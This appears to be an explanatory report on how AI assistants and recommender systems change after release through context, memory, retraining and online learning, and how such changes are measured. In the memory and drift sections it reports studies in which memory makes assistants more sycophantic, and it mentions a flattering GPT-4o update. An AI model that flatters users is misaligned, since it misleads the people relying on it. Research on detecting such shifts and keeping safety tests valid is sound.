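# How Much Deployed AI Products Learn from Their Users After Release

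## What it means for a released product to learn

Many AI products change after release in response to how people use them. A video service chooses its suggestions partly from what a viewer has watched. A chat assistant may keep notes about the person using it, and the company behind it may train the next version on conversations with the current one. People call all of these "learning", though they work differently, reach different numbers of people and take anywhere from seconds to months. Any estimate of how much products learn therefore depends on which of these changes count. For chat assistants, the share that learn can range from almost none to most, depending on the definition.

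### Weights, context and the release cycle

The models inside today's assistants are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training sets these weights. The model produces an output, and where the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. Developers save the weights during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. When a company releases a model, it releases one of these checkpoints.

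A model's answer also depends on its context, which is the text it processes when it answers. The context includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents, instructions or stored notes that the product adds. Changing the context is an easy way to change a model's answers and takes effect immediately, whereas changing the weights requires further training and produces a new checkpoint.

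A product also includes more than its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. This distinction affects what counts as learning, because a system's behavior can change even when none of its models do.

The same survey divides development into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train a base model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They refine the model in post-training, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they build it into a system and release it. In the last stage, they gather feedback from real use and make further changes.

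The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blog post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, January 2026) gives a shorter version of the cycle: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. "Freeze" means that the company stops changing the weights. Users get the same checkpoint that testers examined, and it stays the same through every conversation until the company replaces it. As Barez writes, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning." Companies may well use feedback from users to build the replacement, but they do that training separately from live use.

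### Three levels, and one corrected date

Suppose a user in London asks an assistant when a parcel will arrive, and the assistant writes 4 March as 03/04/2026. She reads this as 3 April, discovers the mistake and tells the assistant to put the day first. What happens to her correction?

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of learning by where the change occurs. Its baseline is a system in which nothing carries over from one question to the next. If a user corrects such a system for putting the month first in a date, it will still put the month first in the next one. Chat products don't work like this, but a bare model that receives single, unrelated questions does.

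At the first level the correction stays in the context. For the rest of the session the model processes it along with each new question and writes 04/03/2026. When she opens a new chat the next morning, the context is empty and the model puts the month first again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented the language model GPT-3, tested this kind of adaptation by putting worked examples of a task into the context, typically 10 to 100 of them, and tracking how performance changed as the number grew. The model's weights stayed fixed. Doubt about calling this learning is about as old as the technique, since the paper itself put the word "learning" in quotation marks when it described the resulting curves.

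The second level adds a store outside the model. The product saves a note such as "prefers day before month" and puts it back into the context in later sessions. The usual design, which ChatGPT and Claude share according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, condenses past conversations into a profile of the user and inserts it at the start of each new conversation. Now the assistant also gets the dates right the next morning. The model's weights haven't changed, though, so if she deletes the note, the assistant goes back to putting the month first. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include in this level the files that an AI agent edits for its own later use and the document collections that a system searches before it answers.

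At the third level, the correction changes the model's weights. The system turns her message into a training signal and adjusts the model so that day-first dates become more likely. This leaves no note for her to read or delete. If the company runs one model for everybody, the change also affects a user in Chicago who was happy with the month first. The effect of one correction would probably be too small to notice, but the effect of ten thousand similar ones might be noticeable.

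Pacchiardi and colleagues put all of this into one expression. Let z be the internal state of the system, which can include past inputs and outputs, stored memories and weights, and let x be the new question. The system draws its answer from a probability distribution

p( · | z, x).

In a frozen system, z keeps the value it had at release, so the same question gives every user the same spread of answers every day. In a learning system, each turn updates z using the question, the answer and any feedback. If the London user repeats her question word for word tomorrow, she can get a different spread of answers because z now includes her correction. The three levels differ in which part of z stores the correction, which determines how long it lasts.

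Real products combine these levels. An assistant with memory also adapts within the session, and a company could update its weights as well. Other cases fall between levels. For example, a document search tool may adjust its own index over time, which Pacchiardi and colleagues treat as partly a change of parameters even if its language model stays fixed.

### Four questions to ask of any product

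Two products at the same level can differ greatly in how much they change and for how many people, so the level alone is not enough for an estimate. Four other facts would help.

Learning after release can vary in four ways. The first is what changes, which could be the context, a stored note, the weights or some other part of the system. The second is whom the change affects. Storage and weight updates can each work separately for every user or centrally for all of them, so either kind of change might affect one person, one organisation or everyone. The third is the update delay, which is the time between the user's action and the change. The fourth is whether a person approves the change before it takes effect. If so, that person can stop a bad change, and testers can examine a fixed version. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, an essay from researchers at the group Aether,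 covers much the same points in discussing how to define milestones for this technology, including how frequent the updates are, which components they change and whether different running copies share them.

Online learning here means repeatedly updating a model's weights from a live stream of user behaviour, and retraining means changing the weights with new data and then releasing the changed model.

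| Route of the correction | What changes | For whom | How soon | Does a person approve it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same session | The context | The user, until she leaves the chat | The next answer | No |
| Memory | A stored note | The user, or her organisation if it shares the store | Usually by the next session | Usually not in advance, though she may be able to delete the note |
| Online learning | The weights | Everyone who shares the model | Minutes to hours | Rarely for a single update |
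| Retraining | The weights | Everyone who gets the new version | Often months | Usually, when staff test and release it |

Products depart from these defaults. A company could keep a separate small set of weights for each customer, or hold back every memory until the user confirms it.

### Does memory count as learning?

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post, ChatGPT is not learning when it recalls a user's name, because it is looking up information in its context and the model has not changed. The post reserves "continual learning", the research term for learning that continues as new experience arrives, for changes to the weights during use. This matches the research field's older focus. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, says the field has historically concentrated on updating a single model's parameters.

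Barez draws the line there for a practical reason. Someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably find and remove a harmful pattern that live use has trained into the model's weights. Changing the weights during use also makes safety tests go out of date sooner, because a test describes the model people are using until the next release only if the weights stay fixed.

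Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory as learning, and they also argue from testing. The results of a test at release are supposed to hold for all users for as long as the version is on the market, which requires that the same input always give every user the same distribution of answers. Memory breaks this condition even though the weights stay fixed. Two people who have used the same assistant for a year may get quite different behaviour from it, and the tests at release covered neither of their histories. The researchers exclude new versions from the provider and extra training that users start themselves, because these are one-off acts and the researchers are concerned with change that happens continuously and without anyone deciding on it.

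The two texts raise the same concern, but the Oxford post says the weights must stay fixed for a test to remain valid, while the preprint says behaviour must. The texts share an author, Barez, who thanks Pacchiardi in the Oxford post for comments on the draft.

Is "looking up" even the right description of what happens in the context? The mathematics makes the contrast with the weights less clean than it sounds. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the basic block of a transformer, the design behind most language models. In that block one layer gathers information from the context and passes a vector to a second layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Call the vector c when the context is present and a when it is absent. Then the second layer produces the same result from a alone if one replaces W with W + ΔW, where

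ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this, because aᵀa cancels against ‖a‖² to leave W(c − a), and adding Wa gives Wc. For a given input, then, putting "day first" into the context has exactly the same effect as a small edit to the weights. But the edit depends on the particular input and, as Dherin and colleagues stress, the hardware never computes it. When the context is gone, nothing is left to save. The result weakens the idea that a model merely reads things off its context, but it gives no reason to treat a correction that vanishes overnight like one that lasts.

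Writers also disagree about whether adapting to context counts as learning. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) concludes that it meets the mathematical definition, though he concedes that the model does not explicitly encode what it observes and relies on prior knowledge and the examples given. He leaves a full description of the process to experiments. The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* sets the definition aside and argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. That is plainly true for date formats, but much less obvious for a skill that takes a person years of practice.

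This may be why *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites the preprint's three levels but still calls continual learning a capability that "largely doesn't exist yet in LLMs" (large language models). The paper considers, among other things, how much a system gets out of each experience. A product that passes the test of keeping a note can still get very little out of each experience.

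The choice of what counts as learning affects an estimate more than most of the data does, so two people could agree on every fact about every product and still report opposite results. If only weight changes during use count, close to none of the big general-purpose assistants learn, and the Oxford post names Claude and GPT-4 as models that learn nothing from their conversations. If memory counts, most of the assistants learn. If adaptation within a session counts as well, every assistant that can handle a follow-up question learns, and the figure is no longer very informative.

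Neither text's definition can be used unchanged to count which products learn. The preprint leaves out new versions, which excludes the route by which one user's chats can affect the most other people. Its definition is also hard to apply in borderline cases. The coding tool Cursor has released retrained versions of its model as often as every five hours, using data from live use, and these could be seen as a series of new versions or as one model that keeps learning. The Oxford definition has the same problem. It would also classify the London user's assistant as not learning, even though the assistant has written dates her way for months because she asked it to.

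From here on, learning after release means a lasting change in how a released product behaves, caused by what its users did with it. A lasting change outlives the session, so a correction that disappears with the chat doesn't count. Memory counts, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Online learning also counts, as does retraining on data from users, even if the new version comes out months later and staff have tested it first. A new version that handles dates better because the company bought better training data doesn't count, since the users had no part in it.

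This broad definition covers both a line of text saved in one person's account and a change to a model that serves everyone, so this report gives separate figures for memory, retraining and online learning instead of a single total. Readers who count only changes to a model's weights as learning can ignore the memory figure.

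## How to measure learning and tell it from other changes

Estimating how much a product learns requires four numbers: how much of its use is involved, how soon the product changes, how large the change is, and how long it lasts. A company can get the first two from its logs. Measuring the other two requires an experiment, because they depend on what the product would have done without the learning.

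### Reach, update delay, size and persistence

Reach can mean the share of use that feeds the learning, such as conversations from accounts whose settings allow training, or the share of use that the learning affects. The two can differ widely, since chats from a few percent of users could train a model that answers everybody. A company can count both from its logs, while an outsider has to estimate them from default settings, surveys and published policies. It also matters whether a figure counts people or use, because a small group of heavy users can produce a large part of the conversations.

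For memory, anyone can measure the update delay by telling an assistant something and then opening new chats after a minute, an hour and a day to see whether it remembers. For retraining, the company compares the dates of its training data with the date of release. This delay can be shorter or longer than the interval between releases. If a company releases a new version every 24 hours and needs six hours to train and test it, the delay is six hours for a user action just before the data cutoff and 30 hours for one just after it.

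The size of the effect is the difference in some measure of behaviour between the product with the learning and the same product without it. A rise in acceptance from 30% to 33% is three percentage points but a 10% relative change, so a reported "3%" or "10%" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is absolute or relative.

Persistence is the part of the effect that remains after a given time or number of updates. To measure it for a stored note, a tester asks the same question a month later, then deletes the note and asks again. For a change to the weights, the tester runs the same questions on later versions, since further training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

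### Designs that isolate learning

The standard way to test a change to a shared model is an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to the updated version or the previous one and compares the two groups over the same days. Cursor, for example, reports A/B tests of its retrained coding models. Random assignment keeps differences between users from biasing the comparison, and running both versions at once does the same for holidays, news and server load.

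Such a test measures the effect of the whole update, which may be larger than the effect of the users' data. Perhaps the new version is better only because it trained for longer. To attribute the improvement to users' data, the company would have to do a second training run, using the same method for the same length of time but with data from elsewhere.

A company can also hold a group of users back from all updates for several months to measure the updates' combined effect, rather than the effect of a single update as in an ordinary A/B test. Some of the difference between this group and other users will come from the old version becoming outdated, for instance if it lacks information about new software libraries.

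Memory needs a different comparison because what it stores differs from user to user. A tester can put the same questions to a long-used account and a new one, each with memory on and off, and repeat every question many times. In the long-used account, the difference between the answers with memory on and off includes the effect of the stored memories and of anything else the switch changes. The new account has nothing stored, so its difference comes only from those other changes, and the tester can subtract it to isolate the effect of the stored memories.

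In the largest comparison of this general kind, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. They also sent the questions to the same models through the developers' interface (the API), where nothing carries over from earlier conversations. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without any user history and 35% of the time in people's accounts. The difference can't all be credited to memory, because a consumer app also adds its own instructions, and possibly the user's location or search results, and the study had no condition with memory switched off.

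A model's answers can change even when the added history comes from a stranger. Wang and colleagues put conversations from an unrelated public collection before exam questions, and for 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten attempts without the conversations. Jain and Park (2025) found a similar problem in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, which used two weeks of real context from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers (45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but some models also became more agreeable when the added context did not come from any user.

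The solution is to control for the extra text. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark of personalization in shopping, kept the question and the candidate products fixed in 500 sessions and replaced the user's history with another person's of the same length. Models picked the product the user had bought about as well with the replacement history as with none, and substantially better with the real one. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) changed only one line of memory, such as a preference for short, simple answers, and kept the question and all other saved facts the same, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from that line.

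Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tracking learning over time by running many copies of a system through long simulated histories, pausing the learning at regular intervals to give each copy the same tests. Without the pauses, the system would also learn from the test questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding assistant makes a million suggestions a day and programmers accept 30% of them. The company retrains the model daily on suggestions from accounts that permit this, then gives the retrained model to 90% of users and withholds it from the other 10%. These numbers are all invented.

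| Quantity | How the company obtains it | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Counts suggestions in its logs | 40% feed the training; 90% come from the updated model |
| Update delay | Subtracts the time of the user's action from the time of release | 6 to 30 hours |
| Size of effect | Compares acceptance in the updated and held-back groups | 30.6% against 30.0%: 0.6 points, or 2% relative |
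| Persistence | Stops training, leaves both versions running and compares again after four weeks | 0.45 points, three quarters of the first gap |

The initial gain across all use is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 points, because a tenth of the suggestions still come from the old model.

How many suggestions does it take to detect a gap this small? For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number needed in each is

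n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With p₁ = 0.300 and p₂ = 0.306, n is about 92,000 suggestions per group, or 184,000 in all. A change ten times as large, from 30% to 36%, would need fewer than 1,000 per group, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

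The formula gives too small a sample because it assumes that suggestions are independent. Some programmers accept nearly everything and others almost nothing, so 50 suggestions shown to one person provide less information than 50 shown to different people. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of suggestions per person and ρ is the correlation between the same person's responses. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and each group needs about 318,000 suggestions shown to 6,400 people.

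A company with a popular product can collect that much data in days. An outside researcher usually can't, so outside studies mostly find large effects or none. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial of personalised assistants, planned for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The gain in the invented example is much smaller, about 0.013 standard deviations.

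### Changes that look like learning

A new model release is the most obvious change to mistake for learning, and an average score can hide it. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified twelve mathematics tasks, then classified them again seven weeks later, after Google had moved it from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It got seven right each time, but three tasks went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. A user who followed any of those six would have seen the product improve or get worse for no visible reason.

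Companies also change the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) and other settings around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in March and April 2026 to three such changes in its coding tool. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning. It then introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful. Later it added an instruction to keep answers short, which coincided with a 3% drop on one evaluation. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback.

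Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting after users asked for it, but this report doesn't count that change as learning after release. Staff chose the setting in response to complaints, and no user data trained the model or was stored in a memory. If changes like this counted, so would every bug fix that follows a complaint.

Asking a model the same question again produces different text, because models usually pick each piece of a word by a weighted random draw. *Ask Again* (2026) put identical questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity repeatedly, and fewer than one pair of answers in a thousand matched word for word. The lists of recommendations in ChatGPT's answers varied much less than the wording, with an average overlap score of about 0.95 out of 1, compared with about 0.69 for Gemini. One changed answer is therefore not evidence of learning, and a tester has to compare how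 often each kind of answer occurs.

Scores can also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for nearly three months. Its average score didn't trend up or down, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series and moved the score by up to 14% of the full scale. They suggest server load as a possible cause, which their data can't confirm. An unchanged model could therefore score differently on a Monday morning than on a Saturday night.

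Finally, people adapt to the product. They learn which requests work, write longer prompts and come to trust the product more or less, which changes acceptance rates and satisfaction scores even when the product stays the same. A trial by Akbulut and colleagues separated the effects of repeated use from those of personalization. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with one of three assistants: one that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile from a survey, or a control that retained nothing between sessions. Several changes over that period, including how close people felt to the assistant and how useful they found it, came mainly from repeated exposure. Without the control group, researchers making a before-and-after comparison would have attributed these changes to memory. Personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice.

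### Tracking hosted models over time

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made "drift" a common complaint about chatbots, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow a request to reason step by step, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The study compared versions that OpenAI had released and contains no evidence about what users did. It therefore doesn't show that a model gets worse with use, although people often cite it for that.

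Later work samples far more often and tries harder to separate the causes of change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) queried twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. It separated questions that events could affect, such as who would win, from questions whose answers should stay fixed, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. If answers to the fixed questions change, the model itself has probably changed. The study found gradual drift and sudden shifts, only some of which coincided with known updates.

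The most sensitive method tracks the probabilities a model gives to its possible first words, rather than the content of its answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour, recorded these probabilities, and compared their averages in neighbouring 24-hour windows. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of tracking. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which outside companies often host, and none were in the 19 models served by OpenAI.

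The absence of flagged changes in OpenAI's models is more useful for estimating learning than the 37 flagged cases. The method can't tell whether a flagged change came from training, a software update or new hardware, but large weight updates from live use should have triggered the alarm. This result applies to the developer interface, where customers expect a fixed version, and is weak evidence about the ChatGPT app. The alarm also required a jump far above the usual noise, so it might have missed a model that changed by a tiny amount every hour.

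Many hosts don't reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got around this by searching for inputs to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words, so that even a slight change in the model affects which word it produces. They followed 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes occurred because the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model, according to the host's public log.

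Consumer apps change more visibly. Vasilyev (*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, 2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 government actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. He used a new temporary chat each time so that memory of earlier chats wouldn't affect the scores. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because he reshuffled the list daily. For four of the five configurations, another 24 days between answers added at most 0.14 points.

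Three changes in the services stood out against this background of little change. Mistral's scores shifted on the day its app moved to a new interface and stayed at the new level. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on exactly the six days when it reported a later cutoff for its training data. Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in mid-September and returned to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev couldn't establish the cause of the Opus 5 change. Learning from users probably doesn't explain either Claude change, because its effects would tend to build up over time, and these changes started and stopped abruptly.

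The cause of a change can also become known afterwards. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran everyday tasks on hosted models once a day and found signs in late July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had worsened within days. OpenAI then announced on 29 July that it had changed the model after release. Without the announcement, the July dip would have been hard to interpret, because ordinary daily swings in the main August run were large enough to reorder the top three models.

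### The goblin habit

All these outside studies can detect a change, but finding its cause usually requires access to the training records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public example of a company tracing a habit to its source.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI staff checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Any of four causes could then have explained the rise: a new release, a prompt, a trend among users, or learning from their chats.

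The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the habit had come from a general fashion among users, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities. The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern but not why the habit kept growing from one release to the next.

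OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many answers to the same task and a reward score determines which kinds become more likely. Staff compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The model also mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI had also included some of the model's own outputs in the examples used for later training, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed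 the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress mentions of goblins.

User complaints helped OpenAI notice the problem by prompting its first search. OpenAI doesn't report that users' ratings or chats fed the reward, which it describes as a signal designed to encourage the personality. It also doesn't say how it built that signal, so users may have influenced it indirectly. On the published evidence, the goblins came from a reward that OpenAI set in training, unlike the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, where users' ratings were part of the reward.

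## Recommenders and advertising systems

Recommenders choose and order videos, products or advertisements for each user. Engineers train them on what people click, watch and buy, often within an hour of the click. Recommenders are the clearest large-scale example of online learning, and several companies have published how long their updates take.

### From a click to the next suggestion

A video platform can't examine every video closely each time somebody opens the app, so it narrows the choice in stages. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Facebook first gathers a portion of the available public content. It then ranks this content by predicting what the user is most likely to find interesting or engage with, based partly on what she has recently liked or followed. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video service,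 has hundreds of millions of candidate videos. For each request, an early ranking stage scores about a thousand of them within tens of milliseconds and passes the best ones to later models, which decide the final order.

The ranking models predict what a user will do, such as whether she will share a video or how long she will watch it, and the system combines these predictions into one score. An advertising system also factors in how much money showing each ad is likely to bring in.

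Next, the platform records what happened. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does this. One data stream contains the information the system had when it chose an item, and another contains what users did. The two arrive out of order, so a program called a joiner matches their records by a unique key for each request. Somebody may buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner has to keep unmatched records on disk while it waits. Most displays lead to no action, so engineers include only a sample of those in the training data and correct the predicted probabilities afterwards.

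Each pair becomes a training example that records the user, the item shown, the circumstances and whether the user clicked. The training program adjusts the weights to predict clicks better, and the live system then receives the new weights.

### One click, worked through

Many recommenders store a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, for each user and each item. In the simplest design, the model multiplies a user's vector u and an item's vector v entry by entry, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of a click:

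s = u · v,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose u = (1, −1) and v = (0.5, 1.5), which are invented values. The score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the model predicts a 26.9% probability of a click.

The user clicks. Let y be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The usual measure of error is −ln p after a click and −ln(1 − p) after no click, and in both cases its slope with respect to the score is p − y. To reduce the error, the training program changes both vectors a little, using their old values on the right-hand side:

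u_new = u + η(y − p)v,  v_new = v + η(y − p)u.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the click gives a multiplier of 0.1 × (1 − 0.269) = 0.0731.

| | Before | After a click | After no click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User vector | (1, −1) | (1.037, −0.890) | (0.987, −1.040) |
| Item vector | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.573, 1.427) | (0.473, 1.527) |
| Score | −1 | −0.676 | −1.122 |
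| Predicted click | 26.9% | 33.7% | 24.6% |

A click moves the prediction by almost seven points. Without a click, it would have moved by just over two, because the model had already predicted that a click was unlikely, so its error would have been smaller.

The click also changes predictions for users who took no action. A second user with the vector (1, 0) had a 62.2% predicted chance of clicking on the same video, and this rises to 63.9% because the video's vector has moved. The first user's vector has also moved, which changes the predictions of whether she will click on other videos.

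Real systems usually take much smaller steps and use longer vectors (Instagram's have 512 numbers). They also feed the vectors into a neural network that uses the same weights for every request. Engineers call the vectors "sparse" parameters, because each training example involves only a few of them, and the network's weights "dense" parameters. This difference affects speed, because a batch of examples changes only the vectors of the users and items in it.

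### Recent history and shared weights

A recommender can also respond to a click without changing any weights, if it takes the user's recent history as an input. Yandex Music uses both methods. Its recommender, described in *Sona Technical Report* (2026), builds its representation of a listener from her plays, skips and likes each time she needs a new track. One store receives events directly from the live stream and holds the last 72 hours of them, up to 1,000 per listener. Another holds her longer history and is updated in batches. A skip can therefore affect her next request almost at once, with no change to the model's weights.

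This history works much like an assistant's memory. A weight update arrives later and can change what other listeners hear. Both are learning after release, but when someone's feed changes within seconds, the cause is most likely their history rather than training.

Yandex has to train its model on the same listening history the model had when it chose a song. If a listener skips the song and the system adds the skip to her history before building the training example, the model will train on information it didn't have at the time. Yandex therefore saves the time at which the history ended for each request, and later rebuilds the history up to that point.

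*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) gives partial evidence of how much each route matters in search advertising. The system summarises each user's history of ad interactions as a vector, which it recomputes whenever the user clicks an ad and weekly for everyone else. In offline tests, out-of-date summaries did much less harm than out-of-date weights. A six-month-old version of the model lost 3.40 points of its gain. Six months is a very long time for a recommender, so this result doesn't show whether hourly updates are better than daily ones.

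### How quickly the weights change

In 2022, ByteDance described Monolith, a training system that sends updated user and item vectors to the live service every few minutes and updates the dense weights once a day, when traffic is lowest. Liu and colleagues explain that the dense weights change more slowly and that the changed vectors take little bandwidth to send. If 100,000 vectors change in a minute, the transfer is only about 400 megabytes, compared with several terabytes for the whole model.

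They simulated different intervals on a public dataset covering seven days of ad clicks. The model trained on the first five days, then worked through the last two in order, predicting each portion before training on it. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one.

| Interval between updates | AUC with online training | AUC without it |
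| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the gain came from updating at all. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02. These results support hourly updates more than the paper's conclusion that the interval should be as short as possible.

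ByteDance also ran a live A/B test comparing online and batch training on one of its advertising models. Online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, compared with less than 0.5% in the simulation. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the batch model in the live test was much older, or the live ads changed faster than those in the public data. Neither figure is a safe estimate for other products.

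Recommendation models have become harder to keep current as they have grown. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance production system changed within ten minutes. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has reported a model of about 200 terabytes. Sending 10% of a model that size, or 20 terabytes, over a 100-gigabit connection takes over 26 minutes, and by then the weights are out of date again. In the paper's tests on ByteDance data, accuracy fell quickly without updates and recovered sharply after each one.

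They solve this by training on the machines that serve the recommendations, whose processors are mostly idle. The changes to the vectors follow a few common directions, so each machine can store them as the product of two small matrices instead of rewriting the whole table. This takes less than 2% extra memory. In tests on recorded data, this method was 0.04% to 0.24% more accurate than methods that send the changes across the network.

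Delays in other recent systems range from seconds to a day. *CS3* (2026) describes an advertising recommender with over 400 million daily users. The system waits after each display to see whether the user responds, then trains on the result. *TubiFM* (2026), a model for ranking films and programmes on a streaming service, has a longer delay. The published figures measure different things, so the last column of the table matters as much as the delay.

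| System | What changes | Published figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | User and item vectors | Minutes | Interval between transfers to the live service |
| *CS3* | Model weights | Usually under an hour, often about 30 minutes | One round of the training process |
| *Sona Technical Report* | Model weights | 45 minutes (median); 60 minutes (99th percentile) | Time from a listener's action to an updated live model |
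| Na and colleagues | Video vectors | About 20 seconds | Time from a training step to the live service |
| *TubiFM* | Model weights | One day | Interval between training runs |

Only the Yandex figure clearly covers the full delay between users' activity and the live model's learning from it. Yandex delivers new weights every ten minutes, but the live model typically lags listeners' activity by 45 minutes, partly because the system collects events into a session for at least 15 minutes before training on them.

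Instagram's 20 seconds also leaves out the time between somebody watching a video and the model training on that view. Before Instagram cut the delay to 20 seconds, new vectors took about five minutes to arrive, and the early ranking stage had vectors for only 10% to 20% of videos made in the last 15 minutes. Afterwards, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and 5% to 6% more new videos reached 10,000 views within three days. Na and colleagues don't attribute all of this to speed. They also enlarged the store of vectors by half and began scoring the 4% of videos that the old system had skipped.

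### Recommenders built on language models

Since 2025, companies have been replacing parts of these systems with models that generate recommendations much as a language model generates text. Each item gets a short code, called a semantic ID, and the model predicts the code of the next item from the codes of earlier ones. At Yandex Music, the code has three parts, each with 32,000 possible values. Similar tracks share the first part, which lets the model recommend a new track that few people have played.

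YouTube has gone further by adapting a pretrained language model. Its engineers trained the model on users' behaviour and on text that connects the codes to descriptions of videos, then launched it on the site. According to *PLUM* (2025), it is their first neural model without large embedding tables. Such a model has no row of weights for each user or video, so a click can influence it only through the user's history or through weights that all users share.

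Systems with the new design can still learn online. Yandex updates the whole model it serves. *PIT* (2026), which Kuaishou tested for 24 days, also updates the table linking items to codes as the model trains on live data. *TAGR* (2026) similarly refreshes the codes for live-stream advertisements to keep up with new broadcasts. In a test on more than 40 million users, it raised advertising revenue by 16.1% overall and by 18.4% for newly started streams.

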